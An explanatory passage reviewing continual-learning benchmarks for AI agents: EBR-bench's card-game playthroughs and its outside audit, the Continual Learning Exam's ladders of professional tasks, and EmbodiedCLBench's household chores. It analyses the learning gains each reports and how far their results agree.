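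For comparison, Epoch also recruited 15 people between mid-July and mid-August through the personal and professional networks of the benchmark's creators, and 2 dropped out early. Their experience with such games varied. They played through a text interface on the same game engine, with the same ten playthroughs. Epoch paid them $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for reaching 10 objectives in a scored playthrough or 50% for reaching 15. The best player completed all 21 objectives.

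Epoch couldn't run its two-playthrough comparison on people because a person can play a game for the first time only once. Instead, it subtracted players' best score in the first two playthroughs from their best in the final two. This may exaggerate how much they learned, because they knew the early playthroughs wouldn't count and might not have tried hard. Epoch reviewed the records and found no one who had treated the early playthroughs as throwaways. Still, the human and AI learning gains measure slightly different things. The players also weren't a random sample, and some weren't beginners.

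### One card, and the gains of the autumn

In September, GPT-6 Astra found a way to bypass most of the game with a card that let it largely ignore fatigue and the cost of travel. *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's staff page for one of the benchmark's developers, reports that Astra got a perfect score this way in more than half of its attempts. Earlier models had played the card without discovering how much it could do. The best human player had also exploited the card.

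Epoch called this a legitimate strategy but banned the card on 22 September and removed it from all the reference material. Epoch wanted to measure whether a model gets better at the game as a whole, not whether it can find "one weird trick". Several other frontier models scored about the same without the card, so Epoch considers their results from before the ban comparable with later ones.

The ban makes sense for measuring a learning gain, because an agent that already has all 21 objectives can't gain any more. But it also removes a useful discovery from the test. An employer might hope that an experienced worker would notice when one tool makes most of the others unnecessary. Astra's perfect scores don't show whether practice led it to the trick, because it could look up every card before its first move and may have recognised the card's potential then. Two-playthrough runs with the card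 allowed could answer this.

By October, Epoch AI had reported that Claude Opus 5.5 completed 5 more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and that other frontier models completed 2 to 3 more. In July, when the measure was new, the gains had been close to zero or negative. Epoch attributes the change to better notes.

The figure for Opus 5.5 comes from "one experimental setting", which Epoch's statement doesn't identify. Epoch now tests new models in three settings, and the highest gain from several settings is likely to be partly luck. Epoch also gives no margin of error for the gains. A rise from about zero to between 2 and 5 in several models is probably not due to chance alone, but the difference between 3 and 5 may not mean much.

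Even the improved models seem to stop learning early. Epoch had also been running series of 18 playthroughs but dropped them in September because the extra practice made little difference.

In one of the three new settings, a head agent can play the games itself or delegate them to as many as four subagents, and up to four games can run at once. The scored playthroughs stay locked until all practice is over. Epoch had seen single agents repeat the same strategies and wondered whether subagents would try a wider range. If they do, the head agent still has to compare their reports and choose a strategy, so EBR-bench would measure how well the group shares what it finds as well as how well each agent learns.

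### What an outside audit criticised

Epoch AI paid Generality Labs, a firm that audits benchmarks, to examine the first version of EBR-bench. The auditors called the game "extremely well constructed" and found one bug, which Epoch fixed. They had more serious doubts about the benchmark as a test of learning. An agent could carry knowledge forward only in its notes and in the summaries from compaction, and the auditors thought the set-up hindered both. Epoch published its replies.

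| The auditors' suggestion | Epoch's reply |
|---|---|
| Run agents without notes or compaction, to see what each contributes | Partly adopted: runs of two playthroughs leave much less room for both |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined: keeping notes in order is part of the ability to be measured |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried with 18, then dropped for cost and lack of effect |
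| Warn agents before compaction, and do it between playthroughs | Declined: agents should be able to cope with compaction |
| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined: users would normally have each developer's own method |

The advice about notes came from reading the ones agents wrote. Agents left contradictory entries in place and filled the notes with anecdotes about particular games instead of strategies that would help in the next one. An entry like "lost four cards to a creature on day 2" would record what happened without any lesson for later games. Reflexion's harness made the model write out the lesson after every failure, but in EBR-bench the agent has to think of doing this itself.

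Epoch says it wants to know how current models perform with little help, and accepts that its benchmark probably doesn't show the most they could learn. The flat scores in July show that the models didn't learn with a simple harness and their own notes, but they are weaker evidence that the models couldn't have learned with a better harness.

The two-playthrough runs don't fully answer the first criticism either. They show that practice helps, but not whether the models carry over knowledge through their notes or through the compacted summaries. Epoch considers it impractical to turn both off, because the models compact several times in a single playthrough. It could still delete the notes after the eighth playthrough and keep the summaries.

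### A ladder of professional assignments

*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) is the largest of these benchmarks. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, each a sequence of five assignments in the same job. In one task, a team uses an old version of an open-source processor design. The agent first lists which later fixes affect the team's chip. It then diagnoses a faulty counter, adapts a fix to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers. Later assignments draw on earlier ones, and the agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and a submission must meet all of them to pass.

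Seventeen combinations of model and harness worked through all 120 ladders in a fixed order, and the harness kept whatever it had saved from one ladder to the next. Each combination did this twice. In the first run, the agent could submit once per level. In the second, if a submission failed, the agent was told the category of its mistake and could revise its work and submit once more.

Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 42.2% of levels in the first run and 47.7% in the second, when it completed 28 whole ladders. The second run was better for 16 of the 17 combinations of model and harness, and the median improvement was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 13.2 points and went from 8 complete ladders to 23. The six models that ran in both of two open harnesses did much better in Hermes-Agent, where they averaged 28.2%, than in OpenClaw, where they averaged 16.8%.

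Despite the benchmark's name, these results provide little evidence about whether agents learn from earlier tasks. The improvement in the second run reflects both the feedback and an extra try, and some agents would pass on a second try even without feedback. The paper notes that it lacks a comparison in which the harness's memory is erased before each new ladder.

The scores within a ladder can't show whether practice on earlier levels helped. In the first run, Opus 5 passed the first level of 95 ladders, the second of 59, the third of 45, the fourth of 30 and the fifth of 24. Its pass rates on the levels it reached were therefore 79%, 62%, 76%, 67% and 80%. The rate hardly falls, even though later levels have longer lists of requirements. The agent may have learned from earlier levels, but selection could also explain this, because only the ladders that suited the agent are left by the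 fifth level. The same selection makes the falling hazard in METR's data hard to interpret.

The strict grading may also make the agents look worse than they are. The grader is a language model that agreed with people on 96.9% of individual requirements. If its errors were random and evenly spread, a perfect submission with 27 requirements would pass only about 43% of the time (0.969²⁷). The actual effect must be much smaller, because Opus 5 passed 79% of first levels, but some of the failures are probably the grader's mistakes.

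### Practice in a simulated household

*EmbodiedCLBench* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) did include runs without practice. Its agents do chores in a simulated home. At each step, the agent sees a picture and chooses from a list of actions, some of which are impossible in its current position. A basic chore, such as putting a cup on a table, takes at least 6 steps. An advanced chore combines parts of several basic chores and takes at least 12. The agent fails if it needs more than 3 extra steps.

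Before an advanced chore, the agent either got no practice or did two related basic chores. After practising, it kept either the full record of those chores in its context or only its own short summary. The researchers tested two models, Qwen3.8-Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, in four harnesses. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and harness, success on the advanced chores was 8% without practice, 35% with the full record and 30% with the summary. Practice helped in every combination, and agents did better with the full record than with the summary in five of the eight. Results varied widely, and with the full record GPT-5.6 Terra scored 52% in Codex but 16% in Hermes-Agent.

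In another experiment, with Qwen3.8-Flash, one practice chore raised the success rate from 8–10% to 28–40%. Increasing the number of practice chores to six brought no consistent further improvement. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents can't extract enough new information from additional experience.

There may have been little left to learn. After practice, agents chose impossible actions 13 to 20 percentage points less often. Every part of a chore follows a similar three-step pattern, such as walking to a cup, looking at it and picking it up, and one example is enough to show this. An agent that has to discover the pattern during the test can easily use up its 3 spare steps. If this explanation is right, practice on an unrelated chore should help nearly as much as practice on a related one, which the researchers didn't test. The agents would still have learned something, but it would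 mostly be how the simulator works, and less how to combine skills.

### How far the results agree

All three benchmarks that compare agents with and without earlier experience had shown a learning gain by October. The household agents with full records had a gain of (35 − 8)/(100 − 8), or about 29%, using the formula of Asawa and colleagues. This is close to the 25% gain of the best system in *Continual Learning Bench*, but partly by coincidence, because a gain depends on how much the designers left for agents to discover and how hard it is to find.

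Across the benchmarks, more practice also often adds little after the first few attempts, but probably for different reasons. In the household, the agents may have learned most of what the practice chores could teach them. In *Earthborne Rangers*, the expert's score shows that the July models still had a lot to learn when they stopped improving. Transmitter mapping is an exception, because new scans kept revealing new transmitters and the agent only had to add them to its list.

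The results on the value of notes conflict less than they seem to. Full records did better than notes for some models and worse for others, but they did better only when the whole record fitted into the context. An agent that has played *Earthborne Rangers* ten times can't use full records, because the record of even one playthrough is too long. The quality of its notes therefore limits what it can learn.

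Progress was slow in *Earthborne Rangers*, whereas ARC Prize found that Astra played ARC-AGI-3 games about as efficiently as people once it understood them. The kind of feedback probably accounts for much of the difference. Each action in an ARC game has an immediate and repeatable effect. A player who chooses a deck in *Earthborne Rangers* finds out hours later how many objectives it brought, and the result also depends on the draw of the cards and on hundreds of smaller decisions. One playthrough is therefore weak evidence about a deck, and the player has to try several decks more than once, as in a multi-armed bandit problem. The booking agent has the easier kind of problem when it learns how a tool numbers its days, but it would have the harder kind if the wholesaler asked it to find out which of several carriers is the most reliable.
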